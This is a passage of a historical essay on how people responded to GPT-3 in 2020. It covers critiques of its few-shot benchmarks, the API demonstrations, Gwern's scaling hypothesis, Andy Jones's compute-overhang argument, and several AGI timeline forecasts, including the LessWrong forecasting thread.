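The criticism of few-shot learning was more damaging. nostalgebraist pointed out that on SuperGLUE the first example helped and later ones added little. The arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved problems, more than anyone who can add would need, so the model was probably using the examples to identify the task, not to learn how to do it. A result in the paper supports this reading. GPT-3 did better at arithmetic with no examples than any smaller model did with them, so most of the skill must have come from training. The argument fits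 the word puzzles less well, because GPT-3 could solve almost none of them without examples.

nostalgebraist would have given more space to an experiment that Brown and colleagues treated as minor. They had defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use them. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". Psychologists give children tasks like this, and earlier language models had found them hard. The paper prints five of GPT-3's sentences, all plausible, with no larger sample and no score.

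In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist added that average accuracy over 42 tests rose steadily with model size, but that results differed widely between tests. On some, accuracy had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, far below the level of fine-tuned systems, while on others the results were too noisy to show any trend. Brown and colleagues had themselves warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The smooth fall in loss was therefore of little use for predicting which abilities would improve next.

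### July: the demonstrations

In June OpenAI opened a test version of its API, an interface through which invited users could send GPT-3 any text and receive a continuation. The model was too large to run on an ordinary computer, so the API was the only way to use it. Users soon tried things that no benchmark covered.

The essayist Gwern (2020), who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was one of the first to be strongly impressed by GPT-3, and urged readers to look at samples because the paper and its graphs didn't convey what working with the model was like. Gwern's collection *GPT-3 Creative Writing* contains poems, dialogues, puns, parodies and stories. It calls GPT-3 qualitatively different from GPT-2 because users could steer GPT-3 with instructions or examples, but would have had to retrain GPT-2.

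GPT-3 reached a wider public when Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration in which it turned a plain English description of a web page into the code for its layout. Max Woolf (2020), a programmer who had built tools for GPT-2, recalled that there had been little excitement before this post, apart from a few blogs, and that the post caught the attention of venture capitalists. Other demonstrations quickly followed, and the technology news site Synced (2020) mentioned a spreadsheet function, a recipe creator, and generators of Google ads and comedy sketches. The AI Index gives July as the month OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, although the paper had been out since May.

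Woolf's post, *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, appeared by 18 July, when Willison (2020) linked to it on his blog. Woolf warned that people posted their best results and often left out the prompt, so viewers could not see how much work the results had taken. When he had GPT-3 write jokes in the style of his tweets, he judged 30–40% of them usable, against 5–10% with GPT-2. He considered this a massive improvement but pointed out that no company could sell a product that failed most of the time. The model was also slow, so a programmer who needed three attempts to get working code might do better to write it by hand. In *GPT-3: What's Hype, What's Real on the Latest in AI*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, even Chokshi and Chen (2020) called the circulating examples cherry-picked.

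OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged caution. "GPT-3 hype is way too much", he wrote on Twitter (reported in Delip Rao, *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*). The *Independent* quoted more of his message on 20 July (excerpted in Mind Matters, 2020). Altman called the model impressive but said it "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes". He added that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only a very early stage of this. He was objecting to people's claims about this model, which does not show that he expected slow progress.

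### Why users and readers disagreed

People who used GPT-3 and people who read its benchmark scores were partly judging different things. A benchmark counts every failure, while a user can try again and keep the best result. On Woolf's figures, if 35% of GPT-3's attempts succeed and each is independent, five attempts yield at least one usable result 88% of the time. At 7.5%, the middle of his range for GPT-2, they do so only 32% of the time. Someone willing to make five attempts would usually have got a usable result from GPT-3 but not from GPT-2, even though GPT-3 still failed on most single attempts.

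In the paper's tables, GPT-3 usually lost to the best fine-tuned system for each task. Users compared it instead with GPT-2, or with having no program for the job at all. nostalgebraist saw little practical use in few-shot learning because a few days spent preparing examples for fine-tuning would normally give better results. That argument is sound for an engineer with one task and a few days, but it is weaker for someone who wants a parody in the morning and a spreadsheet formula in the afternoon. GPT-3's ability to switch between such tasks made some users think of general intelligence, and dozens of separate scores convey that ability poorly.

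Limited access widened the difference in impressions. According to Synced, researchers had to apply and join a waiting list, and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and prominent critic of such systems, had asked repeatedly without success. Many people therefore had to judge GPT-3 from the tables or from demonstrations others had selected.

Prompts were the remaining source of disagreement. Brown and colleagues mostly fixed the wording for each test, while users rewrote their prompts until something worked, so a low score could mean that the model lacked an ability or that the prompt had failed to bring it out. The LAMBADA result, where a change of format and some examples added ten points, showed that the second explanation was possible, and later work made it more plausible. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) describes how researchers in 2022 got large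 language models to solve harder reasoning problems by including the intermediate steps in the examples, or by adding "Let's think step by step". But there may not be a better prompt for every failure. Brown and colleagues had looked for one on the word-meaning test, and GPT-3 still did no better than chance.

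## Mid-2020: the argument that scale could be enough for general intelligence

In the summer of 2020 a small number of people concluded from GPT-3 that AGI might need little more than larger networks. Gwern made the fullest case for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay grew out of notes on GPT-3 in his newsletter, *May 2020 News*, and he had expanded it considerably by *July 2020 News*. The current text also includes dated remarks that he added over the following years. In July, two posts on the discussion site LessWrong took up the same theme. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote about cost in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), and a user called orthonormal wrote about how many breakthroughs were still missing in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (2020).

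Put together, their argument has six steps:

1. A language model's loss keeps falling predictably as developers make the model larger.
2. To predict human text well enough, a model has to represent what the text is about.
3. GPT-3 learned to do new tasks from examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to.
4. A large company or a state could afford a model 100 to 1,000 times larger.
5. GPT-3's design was old and crude, so cheap improvements remained.
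6. AGI may therefore need few new ideas or none, and is likely to arrive sooner than most people thought.

OpenAI had measured the fall in loss and the few-shot scores only for models up to the size of GPT-3. The cost of a larger model can be estimated mostly by arithmetic. Gwern inferred the rest of the argument, and had doubts about some of it.

### How much further the loss could fall

GPT-3's loss had stayed on the predicted curve. Gwern extended the curve to a model with a thousand times the compute, which gives a fall in loss from 1.73 to 1.24. He reasoned that GPT-3 had acquired few-shot learning and a great deal of knowledge by halving GPT-2's loss, and asked what another 30% reduction would bring.

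The halving comes from mixing units. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 10, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Gwern converted this to 3.3 bits and compared it with GPT-3's 1.73, which is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had lowered it by only a quarter. If anything, the correction helps his argument, because a thousandfold increase in compute was predicted to lower the loss by a further 28%, slightly more than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

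He said he did not know what a model would gain from that drop, and that he knew of nobody who did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have.

The curve also might not hold that far. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to conflict at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, and a run a hundred times the size of GPT-3's would take 364,000. A commenter on Jones's post asked whether GPT-3 was already close to the limit. Gwern replied that the limit was very vague and could lie anywhere between 10^4 and 10^6. He thought GPT-3 had probably pushed it further out by reading 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as the models in the scaling study. A run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's would take 3.64 million petaflop/s-days, which exceeds even the top of Gwern's range.

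### From prediction to understanding

Gwern described what a network learns as its loss falls, using rough figures from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A network that has learned how common each letter is gets down to about 5 bits, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. It then learns which words tend to occur together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. Its remaining mistakes are in the content, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer, or that someone is dead ten sentences after describing them as alive.

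Gwern estimated that humans predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. He argued that a model that predicted text this well would need everything people use to guess how a text continues, including logic, common sense and a grasp of other people's motives. He thought the last small reductions in loss would matter most.

He also said that this reasoning had never convinced him before GPT-3 because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Theorists already knew of several methods that would be intelligent given impossibly large computers, and text prediction could have been another. It might also have needed more text than exists. A network might have kept absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason, or stalled because its design was wrong for abstract thought. GPT-3 persuaded him that the method worked in practice.

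That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-3 showed that predicting text produces some general abilities even when a model's loss is well above the human level. Gwern guessed that the human level was about half of GPT-3's loss, and GPT-3 could not show which weaknesses would remain when a model reached it. A scaling law describes average loss, and two predictors can have the same average while failing at different things. A model that beats people at recalling names, dates and stock phrases can match their average and still reason worse. Gwern's argument is sound for a model that predicts every passage as well as a person would, but this is a much stronger condition than an equal average, and nobody had a formula for when a model would meet it.

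### An ability nobody designed

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up tasks from a prompt. Many researchers had expected this ability to require a special design. Gwern saw it as the best example of what he called the blessings of scale, the tendency of problems with small networks to disappear in large ones. He also cited CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning programs. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. When trained on thousands, they began to do well on levels they had never seen.

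Gwern's explanation was that a large network contains a vast number of possible smaller models, and training selects among them. Early in training, a smaller model that has memorised some sums predicts better than one that has not. But GPT-3's training text contains far too many sums to memorise, and storing more of them takes up more of the network. Eventually the most compact way to predict the sums is to do the arithmetic. Gwern thought the same pressure would favour a general method for working out what task a text contains, once the network had seen enough different tasks. He offered this as a suggestion on a question that researchers were still debating.

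He had some support from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues there had used trial and error to train networks with a memory on series of related tasks. The networks learned how to learn, whatever their exact design, and Botvinick described this as "something that just happens".

nostalgebraist's objection applies here too. If the examples in a prompt mainly tell GPT-3 which task to do, it had learned less from them than Gwern supposed. But even on his reading, a forecaster could do little with the result. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that few-shot learning would appear at this size. A surprise of this kind makes further surprises more likely, but it gives no indication of whether the next one will be long-term planning or something trivial.

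Gwern also argued that anyone could easily have foreseen the progress of the 2010s by listening to the right people, such as Hans Moravec and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They had foreseen the general direction when most experts had not, which is a reason to take them more seriously. But Gwern chose them in hindsight, which weakens that reason, because other people must have been just as confident about ideas that failed.

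### What a much larger model would cost

GPT-3 was very expensive by the standards of machine learning. Gwern compared its cost of about $5 million with the Manhattan Project's, which was about $2 billion in 1946 dollars, or $28 billion today. He thought models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, before any savings from better methods.

Jones worked out the economics in more detail. He defined an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody realises it, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. He worried that the world was already in an overhang in 2020.

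Jones added a guess of $10 million for salaries to the $5 million for compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. He concluded that one of these companies could plausibly spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times as large as GPT-3.

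He gave two prices for compute. An Nvidia V100 chip cost $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations per second, which over a year of use comes to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A gaming card at $1,000, used at the full rated speed of its specialised circuits, would bring this down to $25. Jones regarded the lower figure as a floor and strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept developers from reaching it. Applied to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, his prices give these costs for the chips alone:

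| Training run | At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | At $25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times the compute | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times the compute | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Even at the higher price, several companies could have afforded a run a hundred times larger, though one a thousand times larger would have been a major commitment for any of them.

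Jones then considered other obstacles. He assumed that the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later, so a run with a thousand times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. He thought there was enough text, since the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Running the finished model would cost about $2 per page, cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure that anyone could connect 500,000 chips as effectively as 500, and he thought developing the methods might take longer than a few months.

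Chip supply was a harder limit. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1% of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in a quarter, so a run a hundred times as large would take up about a full quarter's sales. He expected several companies to want one, and acknowledged that manufacturers could hardly raise production that much within months.

Jones nevertheless predicted that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times as large at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". This did not happen. Nine months later he called his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times as large within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. He wrote that he had wrongly treated his own reaction as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and he knew of nobody else who had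 done the same. He still believed that companies could spend far more, but persuading them to was harder than he had thought.

The models that followed support his correction. At six operations per parameter per token, DeepMind's Chinchilla used about twice as much compute as GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model used about three times as much. Jones was right that companies had the money, but his forecast failed because he assumed they would soon want to spend it.

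In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern pointed to what he called the neural net overhang. Training a network takes millions of times as much compute as running it once, so anyone with enough hardware to train an AGI could immediately run thousands of copies on the same machines. This suggests that the effects of AGI could quickly follow its arrival, though it has little bearing on when AGI arrives.

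### An old design

GPT-3 used a design from 2018, which OpenAI had kept partly because its engineers already had working software for it. Gwern thought nearly every part of GPT-3 could be better. It read text in only one direction, accepted only short prompts, and was trained on text that included no PDFs, which excluded most scientific papers. It also received text in chunks that hid individual digits. Users found that writing numbers with commas made GPT-3 much better at five-digit addition, so some of its failures had little to do with intelligence.

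There was some evidence that other designs were more efficient than GPT-3's. Gwern reported that someone had tried XLNet, a 2019 language model that can carry information over from earlier text, on a few-shot task. With 0.4 billion parameters, it did about as well as a GPT-3 model with 5 billion. This was one informal test, and Gwern noted that a better design may be slower to train on existing chips, so a model with a tenth of the parameters would not necessarily cost a tenth as much to train.

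Better methods had already reduced the training needed to reproduce some systems. OpenAI changed OpenAI Five, its program for playing the video game Dota 2, many times during training. A new version trained from scratch with the final code needed only 20% as much training to beat the old one in 98% of games. OpenAI pointed out that nobody could have started with the final code, because the engineers had learned how to write it from the long first run.

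This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with Gwern's belief that design matters little once a network is large enough, which would leave little to gain from replacing GPT-3's design. The two claims are compatible if a better design reduces the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor. Hestness and colleagues had found this pattern in 2017, when better designs lowered the error at every size without making it fall any faster. If a new design needs a tenth of the compute, a $364 million run costs $36 million, but each further improvement still takes the same proportional increase in compute.

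Inexpensive improvements did exist, and one of the largest, the 2022 correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, did not change the network's design. In May 2022, Gwern reviewed his essay in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and concluded that researchers had wasted compute on automated searches for better designs, because making a standard model larger worked better. He also thought that simpler networks might replace the Transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. In a later note, he conceded that these networks were still clearly inferior and that nobody used them in practice.

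### How many new ideas were left?

Gwern distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. The strong hypothesis is that researchers need only find a network design that works at any size and on any kind of data, then train larger and larger versions of it. More sophisticated behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on everything it is trained on. He compared larger networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

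Gwern attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, especially its head, Demis Hassabis. On this view, AGI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent one at a time, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive, and will improve with scale once invented. He expected this programme to take another decade or two if all went well. He inferred DeepMind's position from its research and public statements, so people there might have described it differently.

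If the strong hypothesis is true, the date of AGI depends mainly on money and chips, which forecasters can project. Under the weak hypothesis, it also depends on inventions whose timing nobody can predict. GPT-3's falling loss is consistent with both, because DeepMind's view, as Gwern described it, also allowed a good component to improve with size. Few-shot learning is better evidence for the strong hypothesis, since a researcher working module by module would have expected to have to build that ability.

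orthonormal's post shows how this evidence could change someone's mind. Its author had believed that transformative AI was still some breakthroughs away. GPT-3 suggested that the number might be zero, and that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". The idea in the title is that networks may go through something like developmental stages as they grow, with new abilities at each stage.

General intelligence could require no breakthroughs and still be far off. If each new model in the series had a hundred times as many parameters as the last, like the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-6 would have a million times as many as GPT-3. Even if OpenAI never increased the amount of training text, the compute would cost $5 trillion at 2020 prices. But OpenAI could give the name GPT-6 to a model of any size, so the remark is better evidence of the kind of progress orthonormal expected than of its timing.

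Gwern called text prediction a big part of AGI but "not the whole picture", and did not claim that a larger GPT-3 would be enough by itself. He imagined a network a hundred times as large as GPT-3, trained on video, images and robot data as well as text, at the centre of a system that also planned and learned by trial and error. All of these methods existed in 2020, so he could say that no fundamental idea was missing. A sceptic could reply that combining them might take several new ideas. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how much invention would count against it. According to an October 2025 note in the essay, AI had developed roughly as he imagined.

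In a footnote, Gwern tried to derive a date from the argument. He assumed that people's loss was half of GPT-3's, or about 0.86, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match it. If the compute in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in 2027. Alternatively, he took $10 trillion as the price in 2020 and halved it every 16 months, an estimate of how fast hardware and algorithms together were reducing the cost of a given level of performance. The price would then fall to about $1 billion in 2038.

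Both dates assume the strong hypothesis and the same target. They are eleven years apart because they assume developers are willing to spend different amounts of money. Gwern himself called the extrapolation irresponsible. He had found no measurement of human performance on the text in question and had pieced together his factor of two from other tests. The curve he extended also has no floor. If the true floor is near the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated, no amount of spending would bring the loss down to 0.86.

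### Would other laboratories follow?

Gwern expected OpenAI to be alone in believing in scale, in which case spending would grow slowly and the later of his dates would be more realistic. Google had the chips, the money and the people, but in his opinion it lacked the conviction. He thought Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, was too concerned with products such as Google Translate, while DeepMind was content to work through the brain piece by piece with Google's money. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff. It could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale, as a start-up bets on an idea its competitors have dismissed.

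On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted that nobody had since announced a model larger than even Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3 and had 17 billion parameters. He excluded designs such as Google's GShard, which have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token.

Five months was too short a test, since a laboratory needs time to buy chips, write software and train a model. By May 2022, according to Gwern's review, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one to the public, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. When a reader of Jones's post asked about the change, Gwern answered that DeepMind had moved fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He thought Facebook's laboratory was starting to accept scaling only because it needed results. He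 added that he had not really expected otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with his essay's claim that OpenAI's competitors were too hidebound to admit their mistake until it was too late.

Gwern may have been closer to right about what researchers believed. In 2022 he still described scaling as a minority view that most researchers ignored or disliked. But his 2020 forecast went wrong in treating belief in the scaling hypothesis as a condition for large investments. A company can train a larger model simply because it predicts text better and is more useful in products, without accepting any theory of intelligence.

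In his review, Gwern also wrongly predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. In the essay, he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. By his account, that moment came only with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google responded by merging its two laboratories and putting DeepMind to work on a competing language model.

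## Summer 2020: how far individual forecasts moved

Few people published forecasts both before and after GPT-3 using the same definition of AGI. Those who did, or who at least recalled their earlier view, changed their forecasts by very different amounts. A machine learning researcher moved his median five years earlier and an anonymous commenter moved theirs thirty years earlier, while an AI safety researcher's median moved later. Most of the evidence comes from LessWrong, which attracts people who already take AGI seriously.

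### Alex Irpan's two forecasts

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested in robotics, left the clearest record. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work, meaning at least 95% of it. He set his new dates beside those he had given in 2015:

| Chance that AGI has arrived | 2015 forecast | August 2020 forecast |
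|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan's median moved by only five years, but his probability of AGI by 2045 went from 10% to 50%. In 2015 he had put 40% of his probability into the five years from 2045 to 2050, so a small shift in dates greatly changed the probabilities around them. By 2020 he considered that concentration absurd. Machine learning had also surprised him more often than he thought it should, sometimes by progressing more slowly than he expected, so he lengthened the interval between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He moved the 10% date earlier, rather than the 90% date later, because his view of the field had changed.

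He thought he had neglected improvements in research tools in his earlier forecast. Researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools, which is a mistake if the tools keep improving. Small gains also multiply, so ten separate 26% improvements make the whole process ten times as productive.

Irpan had also expected a shortage of labelled data. Most successful systems of 2015 learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and larger models needed more labels. Drawing on the scaling papers of 2017 and January 2020, he estimated that a model ten times as large needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, though the formulas he quotes give about 5.5 and 56. By 2020, methods that learn without labels had improved much faster than he expected, for both images and text. GPT-3 learned this way, so nobody had to check every sentence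 of its training text.

In 2015 Irpan had guessed that half the progress towards AGI would come from more compute and half from better algorithms. He now guessed 65% and 35%. He called this division a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make hardware more useful and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. The shift towards compute still matters for forecast dates, because only a limited number of researchers produce ideas, while consumers all over the world pay for faster chips, and Irpan thought this demand was the much stronger force. He based his view on the recent successes of larger models, and disliked arguments like Hans Moravec's that compare computers with brains.

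GPT-3 had less to do with the change than the date of the post suggests. Irpan wrote that he had already revised his forecast before people began trying out GPT-3, and that GPT-3 prompted him to explain why. The change between his two forecasts therefore reflects five years of research, though the scaling laws or the GPT-3 paper may have contributed.

He found GPT-3 better than he had expected. Its ability to write code interested him most, and he thought it could make programmers much more productive if it became five times as good as in the demonstrations. He saw no good reason to rule out that a model a hundred times larger would be different in kind. But he thought learning without labels might work much less well outside language, and systems had been slower than he expected to apply what they learned on one task to another, so he moved his dates by only a few years. He chose the exact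 number by gut feeling, so his reasons explain only the direction of the change.

### Reactions to the samples

Some LessWrong users who discussed samples of GPT-3's writing changed their forecasts much more. One wrote that they had gone from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10, which moved their median from about 2060 to about 2030. In the comment, the user did not define human-level AGI or explain the change.

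Another user was most impressed that GPT-3 inferred from a prompt that it should write Harry Potter parodies in different styles. The user had thought of earlier GPT models as advanced Markov chains, which choose each word from the statistics of the words just before it, and would have said that the parodies required some kind of reasoning. If mimicry was enough to produce them, reasoning might matter less than the user had assumed.

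A third user felt a surge of alarm, then decided it was mostly unwarranted. They already gave AGI a chance of perhaps 20% within 20 years, and GPT-3 was roughly what they would have expected after GPT-2. They reasoned that if GPT-3 made AGI seem closer, they must have misjudged GPT-2 the year before. The same reasoning applies to other forecasters. The size of a person's shift in 2020 depends on what they had expected as well as on what GPT-3 could do, so someone who had expected the trend from GPT-2 to continue should have moved much less than someone who had expected it to stop.

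### Fourteen forecasts and a combined median

Irpan's new dates led to a larger collection of forecasts. When a LessWrong user plotted them, others noticed that the curve still had an odd shape, with 10% of the probability in the first fifteen years and 40% in the next ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted a thread where everyone could post a curve. He set it up in August with Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, and the research organisation Ought. Participants entered a probability for each range of years, and Ought's program Elicit drew these as a distribution running to 2100. The remaining probability covered later dates and the possibility that AGI would never arrive.

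According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers' account, 14 people took part. The organisers combined the participants' distributions into one, weighting each by the votes its comment had received. The combined distribution had a median of 20 June 2047. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. The precise dates come from the software, and the organisers said they were sharing the numbers mostly out of curiosity.

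The most likely date in the combined distribution was November 2033, more than thirteen years before the median. Many participants considered separate cases, typically expecting AGI between 2023 and 2033 if existing methods were enough, and between 2035 and 2060 if it took fundamentally new ideas. They assigned the remaining probability to AGI arriving after 2100 or never, because people might decide not to build it, a catastrophe might intervene or the problem might be too hard. The distribution peaks in the first range because that range is short, but the median is later because the other cases together have more of the probability.

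Participants did not all forecast the same event:

| Forecaster | What the forecast was for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Human-level or transformative AI | Late 2034 |
| Ethan Perez | One model that can see, talk, act and reason | 2046 |
| An unnamed participant | The first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress | January 2079 |
| Mati Roy | An AI better at any task than any person living in 2020 | After 2100 |

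Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI and some from the definitions, and the combined median mixes the two. Forecasts were also weighted by votes, which LessWrong users give to comments they find interesting or well argued, so entertaining forecasts counted for more. The participants had chosen to take part, on a site where AGI was a regular topic, and could see what others had posted before them. The median of 2047 is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, and since there was no earlier round, it cannot show whether even these 14 people had changed their forecasts.

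The thread is better evidence of how people reasoned, and a few of them changed their minds for reasons unrelated to GPT-3. Pace at first gave a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI on their own. After another user called this wildly optimistic, Pace cut it to 15%, which now also included the chance that civilisation would collapse. Perez raised his probability of no AGI by 2100 from 5% to 15% after a colleague commented on his answer.

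Kokotajlo, Roy, the participant who had said 2079 and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah all later added notes to their answers, and all four had moved their forecasts earlier. The participant who had said 2079 changed their median to 2060, mainly because very large investment in AI now seemed realistic. Roy wrote in March 2022 that someone had talked to him about the scaling hypothesis for many hours and that he could now see a path to AGI by 2040. People whose views have changed are more likely to return and say so, which makes these four updates weaker evidence of a general shift.

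Shah's notes also compare his forecast with the one he gave in 2019. His updated median for transformative AI was roughly 2045, but he then found that he had given about 2040 in 2019, before he read Ajeya Cotra's draft report. The report based its forecast on training compute, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives its median as about 2050. Since Shah had moved his forecast earlier to reach 2045, his median in the thread must have been after 2045. His forecast had therefore moved later between 2019 and the summer of GPT-3, the opposite direction from Irpan's.

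### A one-in-four chance that existing methods suffice

Perez, a machine learning researcher, set out his calculation in the most detail. He estimated the chance of getting AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, and split the work into three stages:

| Stage | Chance of success | Time needed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with human-level ability | 3/4 | 1.5–4.5 years | 2.5 years |
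| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2–6 years | 4 years |
| Adding the ability to act, for example on web pages | 1/2 | 0–6 years | 2 years |

Each stage depends on the one before it, so the chance that all three succeed is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/4. Together the stages would take between 3.5 and 16.5 years, with a median of 8.5. Counting from August 2020, that puts AGI between 2024 and 2037, most likely around 2029.

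For the language model, Perez thought developers could make GPT-3 about a thousand times larger before communication between chips became a serious obstacle, or could use tricks that activate only part of a network at a time. For vision, he noted that researchers had combined the language model BERT with images within ten months of its release. He expected the last stage to work much like GPT-3's few-shot learning, with a model that could follow instructions once it understood text and images.

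He gave the other three quarters of his probability to a world in which AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs. He saw no way to predict these, so he spread 60% evenly over the years to 2100 and left 15% for later or never. This description gives a median of about 2054, because existing methods contribute 25% by 2037 and the even spread adds 0.75% a year, but the curve he drew in Elicit had a median of 2046. Perez later realised that the program's smoothing had made the long tail slope downwards, though he had meant it to be flat. When the organisers replaced the flat tail with another participant's curve, the median moved to 2040. Perez suspected that this counted some routes to AGI twice.

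His three fractions are guesses, and the last is just even odds. His dates depend far more on the 1/4, the chance he gave that existing methods suffice, than on anything else. If he had made it 1/2 and kept the rest in proportion, his median would have been in the mid-2030s, about twenty years earlier. Someone who decided after seeing GPT-3 that no breakthroughs were needed could move their median by decades without changing their view of how fast the work would go. Something like this may explain the commenter's move from 40 years to 10.

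### Reasons to expect a later date

One participant thought that many people had changed their forecasts too much because of GPT-3, and that current methods lacked key insights into general intelligence. That participant still expected researchers to find those insights before too long, given how many were looking.

A user called datscilly relied mainly on the rule that, if nothing is known about how long a search will last, there is an even chance that it will go on for at least as long as it already has. The search for AGI had lasted 64 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. Under the rule, the chance of success within the next t years is t / (t + 64), which gives 25% after 21 years, 50% after 64 (a median of 2084) and 75% after 192. Another user objected that it would make more sense to count researchers' working years, most of which fell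 in the past decade, and this would give much earlier dates. The rule also takes no account of the technology and gives the same answer whether or not GPT-3 works, so datscilly combined it with a second estimate, that AGI would probably come between 2028 and 2045 if the current approach could reach it.

Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and on running neural networks across many chips, made the most pessimistic argument. He believed AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers, and said his opinion had not changed in five years. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, and a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area. Connecting more chips doesn't get around these limits, because the chips have to exchange data, and in some existing networks doubling the number of chips already doubled the training time. Dettmers thought another factor of 100 was realistic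 and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He thought quantum computing might bring AGI between 2035 and 2037, but if it failed, he expected AGI never to arrive.

Another user, who strongly disagreed with such arguments, replied to the part about the speed of light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, nearly the radius of the moon, so a computer the size of the moon could pass signals as quickly as a brain does. The speed of light therefore doesn't prevent a computer from matching the brain, but the problems with heat and chip manufacturing remain.

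Dettmers and Perez disagreed less than their dates suggest. Dettmers's definition of AGI required that it make no "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He had discussed the subject with Perez, and wrote that he would largely agree with Perez if the system only had to solve problems better than humans on average. Changing the definition would have moved Dettmers's forecast earlier by more than any change Irpan made in five years.

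### Kokotajlo from 2020 to 2021

Kokotajlo's curve was among the earliest in the thread, with a 39% chance of AGI before 2030. He reasoned much as Perez had, but gave existing methods a 30% chance of being enough and expected them to get there faster. If AGI needed less than 100,000 times the compute then in use, he thought companies would probably reach it within about five years, since they could already afford much more than they were spending. If it needed more than about 10 million times, it would not arrive without new ideas. He thought the range in between was less likely than the other two cases combined, so his curve had a sharp early peak and a long tail.

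A user called SDM gave only a 5% chance of AGI before 2030. SDM could imagine a larger GPT reaching human level at language within a few years, but thought that long-term planning and discovering new kinds of action were separate problems, each roughly as hard as language. On this view, a very good text predictor might transform the economy and still not be AGI. Kokotajlo replied that other trends pointed to earlier dates. If both compute and GPT's abilities kept growing at their recent rates, a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 would appear in about three years and match people at nearly all tasks involving text. SDM answered that this showed only that language would be solved. They disagreed about whether planning would come with language, and GPT-3's scores could not settle the question.

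Someone proposed a bet at 22%, halfway between their probabilities. SDM would pay $78 if AGI came before 2030, and otherwise Kokotajlo would pay $22. By their own estimates, each could expect to gain $17. SDM accepted, but Kokotajlo saw little point, because if he won he would either be dead or need money much less. This makes it hard to use bets to measure how firmly people believe AGI will come early.

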